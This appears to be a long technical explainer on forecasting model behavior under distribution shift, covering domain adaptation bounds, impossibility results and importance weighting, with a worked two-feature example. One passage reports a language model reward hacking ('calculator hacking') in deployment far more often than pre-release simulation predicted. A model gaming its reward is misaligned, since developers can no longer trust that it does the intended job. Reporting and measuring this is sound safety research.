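# Predicting how a model behaves under distribution shift, from its internal structure and from data

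## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A model is a function whose outputs depend on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The usual guarantees about later performance assume that new inputs come from the same source as those examples, though they often come from a different one. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on an office mailbox and then used on a home computer. The office examples included very little private mail, so the filter may well treat emails from friends as spam.

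Two kinds of evidence can help predict what the filter will do at home. One is data, which here includes the labeled office mail and perhaps a sample of unsorted home mail. The other is the model's internal structure, meaning its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Econometricians were already working on a version of the data problem in the 1970s. Work on internal structure is much younger and comes mostly from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. AI safety involves a harder case than spam, because a language model can behave well in every test its developers run and then answer billions of queries a day, some of them unlike anything in the tests.

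### Kinds of shift, and support

The training distribution gives the probability of each input and label (the correct answer) occurring together in training, and the deployment distribution gives the same probabilities in use. Theory papers usually call these the source and target distributions. Here, P is the training distribution, Q is the deployment distribution, x is an input and y is its label. The joint probability can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between P and Q.

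Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, Q(x) ≠ P(x), but each input keeps the same label probabilities, Q(y | x) = P(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. Under label shift, the distribution of labels changes, Q(y) ≠ P(y), but inputs with a given label keep the same distribution, Q(x | y) = P(x | y). In a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients are ill, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Under concept shift, the label probabilities for a given input change, Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, which Americans call by different names in different regions although the drink is the same.

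The type of shift depends a good deal on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label images consistently. In tables about people or places, changes in how the label depends on the inputs are common, because the tables leave out variables that affect the label.

The data usually don't reveal which kind of shift has happened. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. Suppose that in August 1% of patients have pneumonia, that 90% of those cough, and that 10% of everyone else coughs. About 11% of patients then cough, and one cougher in twelve has pneumonia. By January, 26% of patients cough, and the unlabeled records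 are identical whichever shift caused the increase. Under covariate shift, one cougher in twelve still has pneumonia, and the overall pneumonia rate is a little over 2%. Under label shift, the overall rate must have risen to 20% to produce that much coughing, and about 69% of coughers have the disease.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) makes the stronger claim that deployment labels cannot be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the nature of the shift. If the input fully determines the label, the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold at once, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Otherwise someone has to choose between them based on knowledge of the subject, such as the fact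 that diseases cause coughs and not the reverse, rather than on the sample.

Deployment may produce inputs outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that training data alone can't guarantee correct predictions on such inputs. Suppose a region A of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in deployment, and two possible worlds have the same labels outside A and opposite labels on A. Both worlds generate the same training data, so a learner with only those data ends up with the same predictor in both, and on A that predictor is wrong in at least one of them. With two possible labels, its errors on A in the two worlds add up to Q(A), the share of deployment inputs that fall in A, so in at least one world it gets at least half of that share wrong. Unlabeled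 deployment inputs would show that A exists but not what its labels are.

For text and images, "outside the support" is harder to define. Almost no long conversation occurs twice, so absence from the training data is a poor test of whether an input is outside the support, and the answer depends heavily on which differences between inputs we treat as irrelevant. The looser term "off-distribution" covers inputs that are rare under the training distribution as well as those it never produces.

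### One output, a frequency, an accuracy

Predicting what a model will do can mean predicting a single output, how often a kind of output occurs, or how often the output is correct. People switch between these meanings, but each requires quite different evidence.

There is hardly anything to predict for a single known input, because anyone who has it and the model's weights can run the model and observe what it does. Repeated runs can differ, however, because language models normally pick each next word at random from a set of probabilities. Some variation remains even when the model is set to always take the most probable word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to how servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and a different size can change the order in which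 the hardware adds rounded numbers, and so the result. A single input therefore has a probability of producing a given behavior, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its elicitation probability. Running the same input many times gives an estimate of this probability.

The frequency of a behavior is a property of the model together with a distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write it as

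Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1],

where D is the input distribution, M the model, and C a yes-or-no test on the output, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for making chlorine gas. No y appears in the formula. Nobody needs to know the right answer to anything in order to count how often the model does a certain thing.

Unlike output frequency, accuracy can't be computed without the true labels y. Lipton and colleagues' main example shows the difference. A hospital trains a pneumonia detector on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its training set have the disease, and for months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. The hospital knows that frequency exactly, but it can't tell from the outputs alone whether the detector is still accurate. There may be an outbreak, in which case the true rate could be even higher, because a detector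 trained when the disease was rare will tend to call doubtful cases healthy. Or the hospital may have bought a new X-ray machine, and the detector may be misreading its images.

The distinction between the frequency of a behavior and accuracy is less sharp for language models, because a grader (often another model) can judge many kinds of misconduct from the transcript. Producing forbidden content can therefore be measured as a behavior, although checking whether medical advice is correct still requires facts outside the transcript.

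### What is missing when one could simply run the model

Running a model on one input takes little compute, so a forecast is useful only when we lack the deployment inputs, their frequencies, or their labels, or when the inputs are easy to generate but there are far too many to run.

When the inputs a model will receive in deployment aren't available, an obvious substitute is inputs from an earlier model's deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehavior in 20 categories with an automatic grader. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic. Across several releases, for misbehaviors whose true rate had changed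 by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On GPT-5.4, though, it was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because the rates in many categories had barely changed.

The largest miss on GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (collecting the training reward without doing the intended job). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. The error came mostly from the simulated environment, including its tools, rather than from stale conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. When a model works with tools, its input includes whatever the tools send back, and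 a log of old conversations doesn't contain the replies that a new model's tool calls would have received. Successive releases of one product, a few months apart, are also a mild shift, and a product with no predecessor has no log to use.

Evaluations can also miss a behavior simply because it is rare. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries has a 99.9% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000, but will occur about a thousand times in a billion. Wu and Hilton put the limit of plain sampling at a probability of roughly 1/n for n samples. Well below that, the count is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They add that such small probabilities matter because a shift in the inputs, especially one that an attacker chooses,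 can make rare inputs common.

Jones and colleagues get past the sampling limit by extrapolation. They measure the elicitation probability of each test query, track how the largest values grow with the number of queries, and extend the curve. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they draw both sets of queries from the same distribution by design, so the method accounts for an increase in the number of queries but not for a shift in their distribution.

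The approaches a forecaster can use depend on the evidence available. Zhao sorts the data-based approaches by whether some deployment inputs are available or only several sets of training data. In the table, a density ratio is the probability of an input in deployment divided by its probability in training, and an environment is one of several settings, such as different hospitals, that supply data with different distributions.

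| Approach | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between distributions | Labeled training data, unlabeled deployment inputs | An upper bound on deployment error |
| Reweighting by density ratios | The same, plus training support that covers deployment | An estimate of deployment accuracy |
| Invariance | Labeled data from several environments | A predictor meant to hold up in new environments |
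| Accuracy estimation without labels | A trained model, labeled training data, unlabeled deployment inputs | An estimate of deployment accuracy |
| Running the model on borrowed inputs | A model, inputs like those of deployment, a test on outputs | The frequency of a behavior |
| Examining internal structure | Weights, plus some inputs or a description of them | A forecast of behavior |

### A running example

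A problem with two binary features is enough to show most of these differences. It is a variant of the "two-bit environments" in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021), which are a simplified version of an image task. In the image task, a model classifies handwritten digits as low or high, and the images are tinted red or green so that the color usually indicates the right answer. One binary feature represents the digit's shape and the other its color.

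Let X1, the shape, be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The label Y equals X1 with probability 0.85. The color X2 equals Y with probability 0.95 in training and 0.10 in deployment, whether or not Y matched X1. (Kamath and colleagues generate X1 from Y instead. With balanced labels the probabilities are the same, as *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) notes.) Rule A outputs X1 and has accuracy 0.85 in both distributions. Rule B outputs X2 and has accuracy 0.95 in training and 0.10 in deployment.

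The two features agree when both match Y or when both miss it. In training that has probability 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815, and in deployment 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.22. Symmetry splits each total evenly between two cells:

| X1 | X2 | Probability in training | Probability in deployment | Chance that Y = +1, training | Chance that Y = +1, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4075 | 0.11 | 0.991 | 0.386 |
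| +1 | −1 | 0.0925 | 0.39 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.0925 | 0.39 | 0.770 | 0.019 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.4075 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.614 |

This shift changes the distribution of the label given the input, and it also changes the input frequencies. It is not covariate shift, because the last two columns show that the probability of each label changes in every cell. It is not label shift either, because Y is +1 half the time in both distributions, while the distribution of color given the label changes. All four cells have positive probability in training, so the problem is not a lack of support. A million more training examples would let us estimate the training columns to several decimal places but would not reduce our uncertainty about the deployment columns. If we ignore X2, however, there is no shift, and Y equals X1 with probability 0.85 in both distributions.

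Training on accuracy favors rule B. In training, the color is right 77% of the time when the features disagree, and no rule that uses both features can exceed 95% accuracy. In deployment, the best rule is to output the opposite of X2, which is right 90% of the time. Nobody would arrive at that rule from the training data.

Both rules output +1 exactly half the time, in training and in deployment, so a monitor that tracked only the frequency of each output would miss the fall in rule B's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.10. Unlabeled deployment inputs would show that the features now disagree with probability 0.78, up from 0.185 in training, which means that the two rules give different answers on most deployment inputs. When the rules differ, exactly one is right, but we can't tell which without labels.

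Someone who could read a trained model's weights and found that its output depended only on X2 would know its answer in all four cells. If they also knew how often each cell occurs in deployment, they could find the frequency of any behavior by adding the frequencies of the cells where it occurs. They could not derive the accuracy of 0.10 this way, because it depends on how often X2 matches Y in deployment, which cannot be learned from the weights.

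## Distance between distributions and the bounds of domain adaptation theory

A simple way to forecast deployment error, the share of deployment inputs that a classifier gets wrong, is to measure how far the deployment inputs are from the training inputs and add an allowance for that distance to the training error. Domain adaptation theory turns this idea into a theorem that puts an upper limit on deployment error. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave the theorem its standard form, for classifiers that choose between two labels.

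### The bound and its proof

Let H be the class of rules that a learner can choose from, for example all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. Let err_P(h) be the probability that rule h is wrong on the training distribution P, and err_Q(h) the same probability on the deployment distribution Q. Every rule h in H then satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

Here d(P, Q) is the HΔH divergence (read "H delta H"). Half of it equals the largest change, between training and deployment, in how often two rules in H disagree:

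½ d(P, Q) = max over g, g′ in H of |Q(g ≠ g′) − P(g ≠ g′)|,

where P(g ≠ g′) is the probability that g and g′ give different outputs on a training input. No labels appear in this formula. A cruder version of the bound uses the largest change in the probability of any event whatever. Ben-David and colleagues dropped that version because finite samples can't pin the quantity down for arbitrary distributions, and because it counts changes that matter to no rule in H. If photographs get darker but no rule in H responds to brightness, the HΔH divergence doesn't grow.

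The remaining term, λ, is the joint error of the best single rule for both distributions:

λ = min over g in H of [err_P(g) + err_Q(g)].

Call the rule that achieves this minimum h\*. The proof compares h with h\* in three steps.

1. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either h\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h\*) + Q(h ≠ h\*).
2. The rate of disagreement between h and h\* changes by at most half the divergence. So Q(h ≠ h\*) ≤ P(h ≠ h\*) + ½ d(P, Q).
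3. Whenever h and h\* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h\*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h\*).

Combining the three gives a bound of err_P(h) plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the two errors of h\*. The argument doesn't restrict how P and Q differ, so the bound holds under covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. However, it is difficult to evaluate numerically.

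### Estimating the divergence

The divergence between equal-sized samples of unlabeled training and deployment inputs can be computed from the errors of a classifier trained to guess which sample each input came from. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction a of the training inputs and a fraction b of the deployment inputs, half the divergence is 1 − (a + b). This is 0 if the classifier can do no better than chance and 1 if it separates the samples perfectly. The classifier must be built from two rules in H, assigning an input to one sample if the rules disagree on it and to the other if they agree.

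Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even when H contains only linear rules. An imperfect classifier makes more mistakes, so the estimate comes out too low, which is the wrong direction for an upper limit on error. There is also a correction for sampling. With m unlabeled inputs from each distribution and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound grows by

4 √[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m],

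where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones on one type of product and testing it on another. Their features were the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, so v was 1,601, and they had at most 6,000 unlabeled reviews of each type. At that size the correction is about 9, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. They left the correction out, and they also ignored λ because they assumed that one good sentiment rule probably exists for all products. Even then, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to apparel was well above ½. The distances did rank the sources correctly, since training on more distant products gave higher error on apparel. This ranking helps in choosing between sources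 of training data, but it doesn't predict the size of the error.

A richer class of rules can loosen the bound by increasing the divergence. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled sets of points that a straight line fails to separate but a curved boundary separates fairly well. The same data therefore have a small divergence for straight lines and a large one for curved boundaries. A large neural network can presumably tell daytime photographs from night ones almost without error, and if H is that rich, half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound permits any error. According to *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating performance under shift, people can seldom get deployment performance directly from such bounds because the divergence is difficult to estimate.

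### The bound on rules A and B

In the running example everything is known, so none of these estimation problems arise. Let H contain only rule A, which outputs the shape, and rule B, which outputs the color. They disagree with probability 0.185 in training and 0.78 in deployment, so half the divergence is 0.595. Rule A has error 0.15 in both distributions, a total of 0.30. Rule B has error 0.05 in training and 0.90 in deployment, a total of 0.95. Rule A has the smaller total, so λ = 0.30.

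For B, the bound is 0.05 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 0.945, and the true error is 0.90. For A, the bound is 0.15 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 1.045, and the true error is 0.15. Both bounds are valid, but the one for A, the sound rule, is useless because it exceeds 1, and it is higher than the one for B, the unsound rule.

This will happen whenever the unsound rule fits the training data better. The divergence and λ are properties of the class H and are the same for every rule in it, so the bound always ranks rules by their training error alone. The proof shows why the bound on A is loose. A is itself h\*, so its disagreement with h\* is zero on both distributions, but the bound still includes a divergence term set by the pair of rules in H whose disagreement differs most between the two distributions.

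### Why λ needs deployment labels

λ contains err_Q(h\*), an error rate in deployment, and nobody can compute that without deployment labels. The running example shows how much room this leaves. Keep the training distribution and the unlabeled deployment inputs exactly as they are, and let the deployment labels vary. λ can then be anything from 0.05 to 0.71. In one of these alternatives, color is right 85% of the time in deployment and shape only 10% of the time, a mirror image of the original. The features still disagree on 78% of inputs, but now B is the sound rule, with error 0.15, and A has error 0.90.

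Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labeled deployment data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. A forecaster with that data would not need the bound either, because about 400 labeled deployment examples are enough to measure one fixed rule's accuracy to within about five percentage points. In practice, people assume that λ is small, which is a judgment about the subject matter that unlabeled data can't confirm. The assumption is plausible for product reviews, since "excellent" is praise whether it describes a toaster or a novel.

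### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no method can avoid either the divergence term or the λ term in general, even if it uses the deployment inputs. The paper considers three assumptions: the divergence is small, λ is small, and the shift is a covariate shift, so that each input keeps its label probabilities. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning, by the bound above. Covariate shift plus only one of the others is not enough, because for every learner, and for samples of any size, there is a deployment labeling on which the learner's error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

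Their construction for the case where λ may be large uses points on a line, numbered in order. Training inputs come only from the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0. Deployment inputs come only from the even-numbered points, which all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. As with the two worlds in the previous section, a learner receives the same data in both, and the errors of whatever rule it produces add up to 1 across the two worlds. Covariate shift holds in both because no point occurs with two labels in either world.

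If H consists of threshold rules, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it, two rules disagree exactly on the interval between their cutoffs. Because the odd and even points are finely interleaved, any interval holds nearly the same share of each, so the divergence is close to zero even though the two supports have no point in common. A small divergence is therefore no evidence that the training data cover the deployment inputs.

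For the case where the divergence may be large, suppose that training inputs spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, while deployment inputs come only from a short stretch at the upper end. The training labels are 0 on a stretch twice as long just below that one, and 1 everywhere else. A rule that always outputs 1 is wrong in training only on the stretch of zeros. A rule that outputs 1 until the zeros begin and 0 from there on is wrong in training only on the last stretch. The first rule is perfect in deployment if the labels there are 1, and the second is perfect if they are 0, so λ is small either way. The odd-and-even device, applied inside the last stretch, keeps the covariate shift assumption true in both cases, so again the learner cannot tell whether the deployment labels are 0 or 1.

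The problem doesn't require disjoint supports, though they simplify these proofs. It also arises when the missing points have a training probability so small that a sample of realistic size is unlikely to include them. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with images or long texts, the same input will rarely appear in both the training and deployment samples. The covariate shift assumption is then compatible with almost any deployment labels, so it helps the forecaster very little.

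Real labels rarely alternate between neighboring points. The theorems cover the worst case, and they do not rule out that a further assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have the same label, could make a forecast reliable. They do show that any guarantee requires some further assumption.

### When matching the representations raises the error

The bound has strongly influenced how people train models. Since a larger divergence raises the limit on deployment error, it seems sensible to make the divergence small. In domain-adversarial training, one network turns each input into a representation (a list of intermediate numbers), and a second network predicts from the representation whether the input came from training or deployment. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer tell them apart, while keeping the error on labeled training data low.

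Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example in which a representation makes the two distributions identical, but a model trained on it fails in deployment. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 on the upper half of that range. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 on the lower half. A rule that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0 for interval rules. Suppose a representation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. But the label is now 1 above ½ in training and 1 below ½ in deployment. Any rule that uses only the representation is therefore right on a given value in one distribution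 and wrong on it in the other. Its two error rates add up to 1, so a model with no training error is wrong on every deployment input.

The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1. The training error and the divergence both fall to zero, so someone who watched only those two would expect a perfect model.

A difference in label frequencies can also force errors. If the representation has the same distribution in training and deployment, any rule based on it outputs 1 equally often in both. When the true share of 1s differs, this frequency can't match both shares, so the two error rates must add up to at least the difference. In the earlier cough example under label shift, pneumonia rose from 1% to 20% of patients, so a perfectly matched representation would force the two error rates to total at least 0.19. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers imperfectly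 matched representations.

They also ran domain-adversarial training on four transfer tasks between digit-image datasets with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the deployment set rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as training accuracy kept improving. This fits their theory, although the experiment doesn't isolate digit frequencies as the cause.

### Tighter bounds and what they assume

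Later researchers have mostly tried to shrink the divergence term, replace λ, or do both. Redko and colleagues' survey lists 24 groups of learning bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that can't be estimated.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, worked on the divergence. They fix the rule h whose error is in question and search only for a second rule to compare it with, rather than for the worst pair. They also measure the change in disagreement with an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from information theory. For the KL version the bound is

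err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + √(2 D_h) + λ,

where D_h is never larger than the ordinary KL divergence between the two input distributions. λ stays. In the running example D_h is 0.834 for both rules, so the divergence term is 1.29, more than twice the original 0.595. A sharper form of their bound, with one more optimization in it, gets back to 0.595. Their experiments show improved accuracy on three adaptation benchmarks, which is evidence that the measure is a good training objective. It is not evidence about forecasting.

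Zhao and colleagues replaced λ with the average difference between the training and deployment label probabilities, taken over whichever of the two input distributions makes it smaller. This term is zero under covariate shift. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because it requires the class H to contain the labeling rules themselves. Otherwise, every term can be near zero while the error is 1, as with threshold rules and the odd and even points. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), which proposes another bound for both kinds of shift, adds that the replacement term can't be estimated when the supports differ, because nobody can sample the training labels of inputs that never occur in training.

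The most practical attempt is by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They define the disagreement discrepancy between a model h and another rule g as

Δ(h, g) = Q(h ≠ g) − P(h ≠ g).

If g is the true labeling rule, the deployment error of h is exactly its training error plus the discrepancy Δ(h, g). Because g is unknown, the method trains a substitute, called a critic, to agree with h on the training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the deployment inputs. The critic is a linear classifier on the model's internal features or output scores. The bound relies on the assumption that the discrepancy for g is no larger than the critic's. Under that assumption, deployment error is at most training error plus the critic's discrepancy plus a sampling term, and the bound requires neither λ nor a search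 over pairs of rules.

They justify the assumption by arguing that nobody chose the true labels to make h fail, whereas the critic is trained for that purpose. If some simple rule fits the training labels and contradicts h in deployment, the critic's training will probably find it. They add that if the true labels were ever the worst case, we would see models with exactly 0% accuracy.

On 11 image benchmarks, excluding models with domain-adversarial training, the true error stayed within the limit in 98.9% of cases when the critic used output scores and in every case when it used the full features. The limits differed from the true error by an average of 0.15 and 0.28, respectively. Four existing methods for estimating accuracy came closer, differing by 0.07 to 0.11 on average, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. A small deployment sample loosens the limit considerably.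 Some of the benchmarks had only 68 test images, which alone adds about 0.18 to the limit.

For models with domain-adversarial training, the version of the bound that uses output scores held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted a weakness there, because that kind of training removes the differences a critic would need. They also note that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so deployment labels could be used to check whether it holds for a given shift. A rougher check that needs no labels is a score based on how quickly the critic learns to agree with the model on the training inputs. Slow learning suggests that the critic has too few features and that the bound may be too low. The score correlates roughly with how tight the bound is, though Rosenfeld and Garg call it far from perfect.

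Rosenfeld and Garg assume that one labeling rule holds in both training and deployment. The running example breaks this assumption because the label probabilities for each input change, so their limit on the error need not hold. Among rules that use the two features, the best critic for B is A, with a discrepancy of 0.595. The resulting limit for B is 0.645, well below its true error of 0.90.

| Bound | Added to training error | Limit for A (true error 0.15) | Limit for B (true error 0.90) |
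|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | 0.595 + λ of 0.30 | 1.045 | 0.945 |
| Wang and Mao, KL version | 1.292 + λ of 0.30 | 1.742 | 1.642 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, without sampling term | 0.595 | 0.745 | 0.645 (too low) |

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new error benchmark that sharpens the classical guarantee. It also studies learners that may inspect the unlabeled deployment inputs and refuse to produce a predictor. In that setting, it proves that for linear classifiers in n dimensions with Gaussian training inputs, the computation needed to come within ε of the benchmark grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the exponent. This bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, a class that includes many standard methods.

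*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the probability of each label given the input change, but requires the user to cap how far it may move from its training value. Its bounds cover every deployment distribution within the cap. This makes the assumption explicit, as a number the user has to choose. In the running example, these probabilities move by 0.72 on average over deployment inputs, and it is hard to see why anyone would allow for so large a change before seeing deployment labels.

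## Reweighting training data under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a labeled training set may already contain the examples we need to estimate a model's accuracy in deployment, but in the wrong proportions. A hospital that moves a diagnostic model from younger patients to older ones probably has some older patients in its records, and it can give each of them more weight. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed this correction, known as importance weighting, for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Importance weighting needs stronger assumptions than the bounds in the previous section, but it gives an estimate of deployment error rather than only an upper limit.

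### The identity behind the weights

Let L(x, y) be the loss of a fixed model on input x with label y, for example 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss in deployment is

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(x) Q(y | x) L(x, y),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Covariate shift lets us replace Q(y | x) with P(y | x). If P(x) is positive wherever Q(x) is, we can also multiply and divide by P(x):

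E_Q[L] = Σ P(x) P(y | x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · L(x, y) = E_P[w(x) L(x, y)].

The weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the density ratio. To estimate deployment loss, a forecaster averages w(x)L(x, y) over labeled examples from the training distribution. The model must not have trained on those examples, because a network that has fitted all of its training data has zero error on that data under any weights.

The frequency of a behavior doesn't depend on the true labels, so a weighted average over the training data gives the right frequency even if the label probabilities have shifted, as long as the training data covers the inputs that occur in deployment.

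In practice nobody knows w(x) and someone has to estimate it. An obvious way is to estimate both densities and divide, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that this tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is itself a hard problem. A common alternative is to train a classifier on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs to guess which set each came from. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment, Bayes' theorem gives

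w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

An input with a probability c(x) of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The method needs no deployment labels, but it does need accurate probabilities. When c(x) is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. For example, increasing c(x) from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the weight from about 49 to 99. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) avoids training a separate classifier by taking the density ratio from a model that matches images with text. It uses prompts such as "A photo of food" to describe the deployment images.

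### Variance and effective sample size

A weighted average can be correct on average and still be far off in any one sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate the problem to the second moment of the weights. Call it d₂:

E_P[w] = 1, E_P[w²] = d₂, Var_P(w) = d₂ − 1.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted estimate from n examples is at most d₂/n. This suggests using n/d₂, the effective sample size, as a rough estimate of how many deployment examples would give about the same precision.

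Suppose a vision model has 1,000 labeled test photographs, of which 1% show night scenes, and that 80% of deployment photographs will be taken at night. Each of the 10 night photographs gets a weight of 0.80/0.01 = 80, and each of the 990 daytime photographs gets 0.20/0.99 ≈ 0.202. Then

d₂ = 0.01 × 80² + 0.99 × 0.202² ≈ 64.04,

and the effective sample size is about 16. If the model is right on 9 of the 10 night photographs and on 95% of the daytime ones, the forecast is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.91. One more mistake at night would lower it to 0.83.

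With only 100 photographs, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no night scenes. Every weight would then be 0.202. People often compute the effective sample size from the sample's weights as (Σw)²/Σw², which would give 100, the maximum, because the weights are equal. The average weight would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.202 when it should be close to 1.

The same thing can happen when training covers every deployment input in principle. Cortes and colleagues consider inputs that follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation 1 in training and 10 in deployment. A training sample of 10,000 will usually contain nothing more than 4.3 from the center, but about two thirds of deployment inputs lie farther out. The few most extreme training points get enormous weights and dominate the average. For such bell curves, d₂ is finite only if the training standard deviation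 is more than about 0.71 times the deployment one. They also trained classifiers on a two-dimensional version. When the ratio of training to deployment standard deviation was 0.3, the error was still near 50% with 5,000 examples, while at 0.75 learning succeeded fairly quickly.

A forecaster can reduce the variance by capping the weights or raising them to a power between 0 and 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a smaller exponent reduces the variance caused by large weights but corrects less of the shift. In the photograph example, taking square roots of the weights raises the effective sample size from 16 to about 286. But night photographs then make up only 17% of the weighted average, compared with 80% of deployment, so the forecast has less variance but describes the wrong mixture of photographs.

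### Weighting rules A and B

The running example shows what happens when the label probabilities change and the forecaster assumes that they don't. Rule A outputs the shape and rule B outputs the color. The weights depend only on whether the two features agree, so the four cells reduce to two cases:

| | Features agree | Features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in training | 0.815 | 0.185 |
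| Probability in deployment | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 4.22 |
| Accuracy of A in training | 0.991 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy of B in training | 0.991 | 0.770 |
| Accuracy of A in deployment | 0.386 | 0.981 |
| Accuracy of B in deployment | 0.386 | 0.019 |

Multiplying each training probability by its weight gives the deployment probability, so the weighted forecasts are

A: 0.22 × 0.991 + 0.78 × 0.230 ≈ 0.40,
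B: 0.22 × 0.991 + 0.78 × 0.770 ≈ 0.82.

The true deployment accuracies use the last two rows of the table:

A: 0.22 × 0.386 + 0.78 × 0.981 ≈ 0.85,
B: 0.22 × 0.386 + 0.78 × 0.019 ≈ 0.10.

The weighted forecast therefore ranks the rules in the wrong order by a wide margin. Its total error across the two rules is also larger than with no correction. A's unweighted training accuracy of 0.85 matched its deployment accuracy exactly, but weighting changed the forecast to 0.40. For B, the weighted forecast is a little closer to the truth than the training accuracy of 0.95, but is still off by 0.72. Weighting failed because it gave more weight to inputs where the features disagree, and on those inputs the color was usually right in training but is almost always wrong in deployment.

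Inspecting the weights would not reveal this. They are the true density ratios, the training data cover all four cells, and d₂ is only 3.35, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 299. Reweighting with them still correctly predicts how often the two rules disagree, because that frequency doesn't involve the labels.

### Weighting the loss during training

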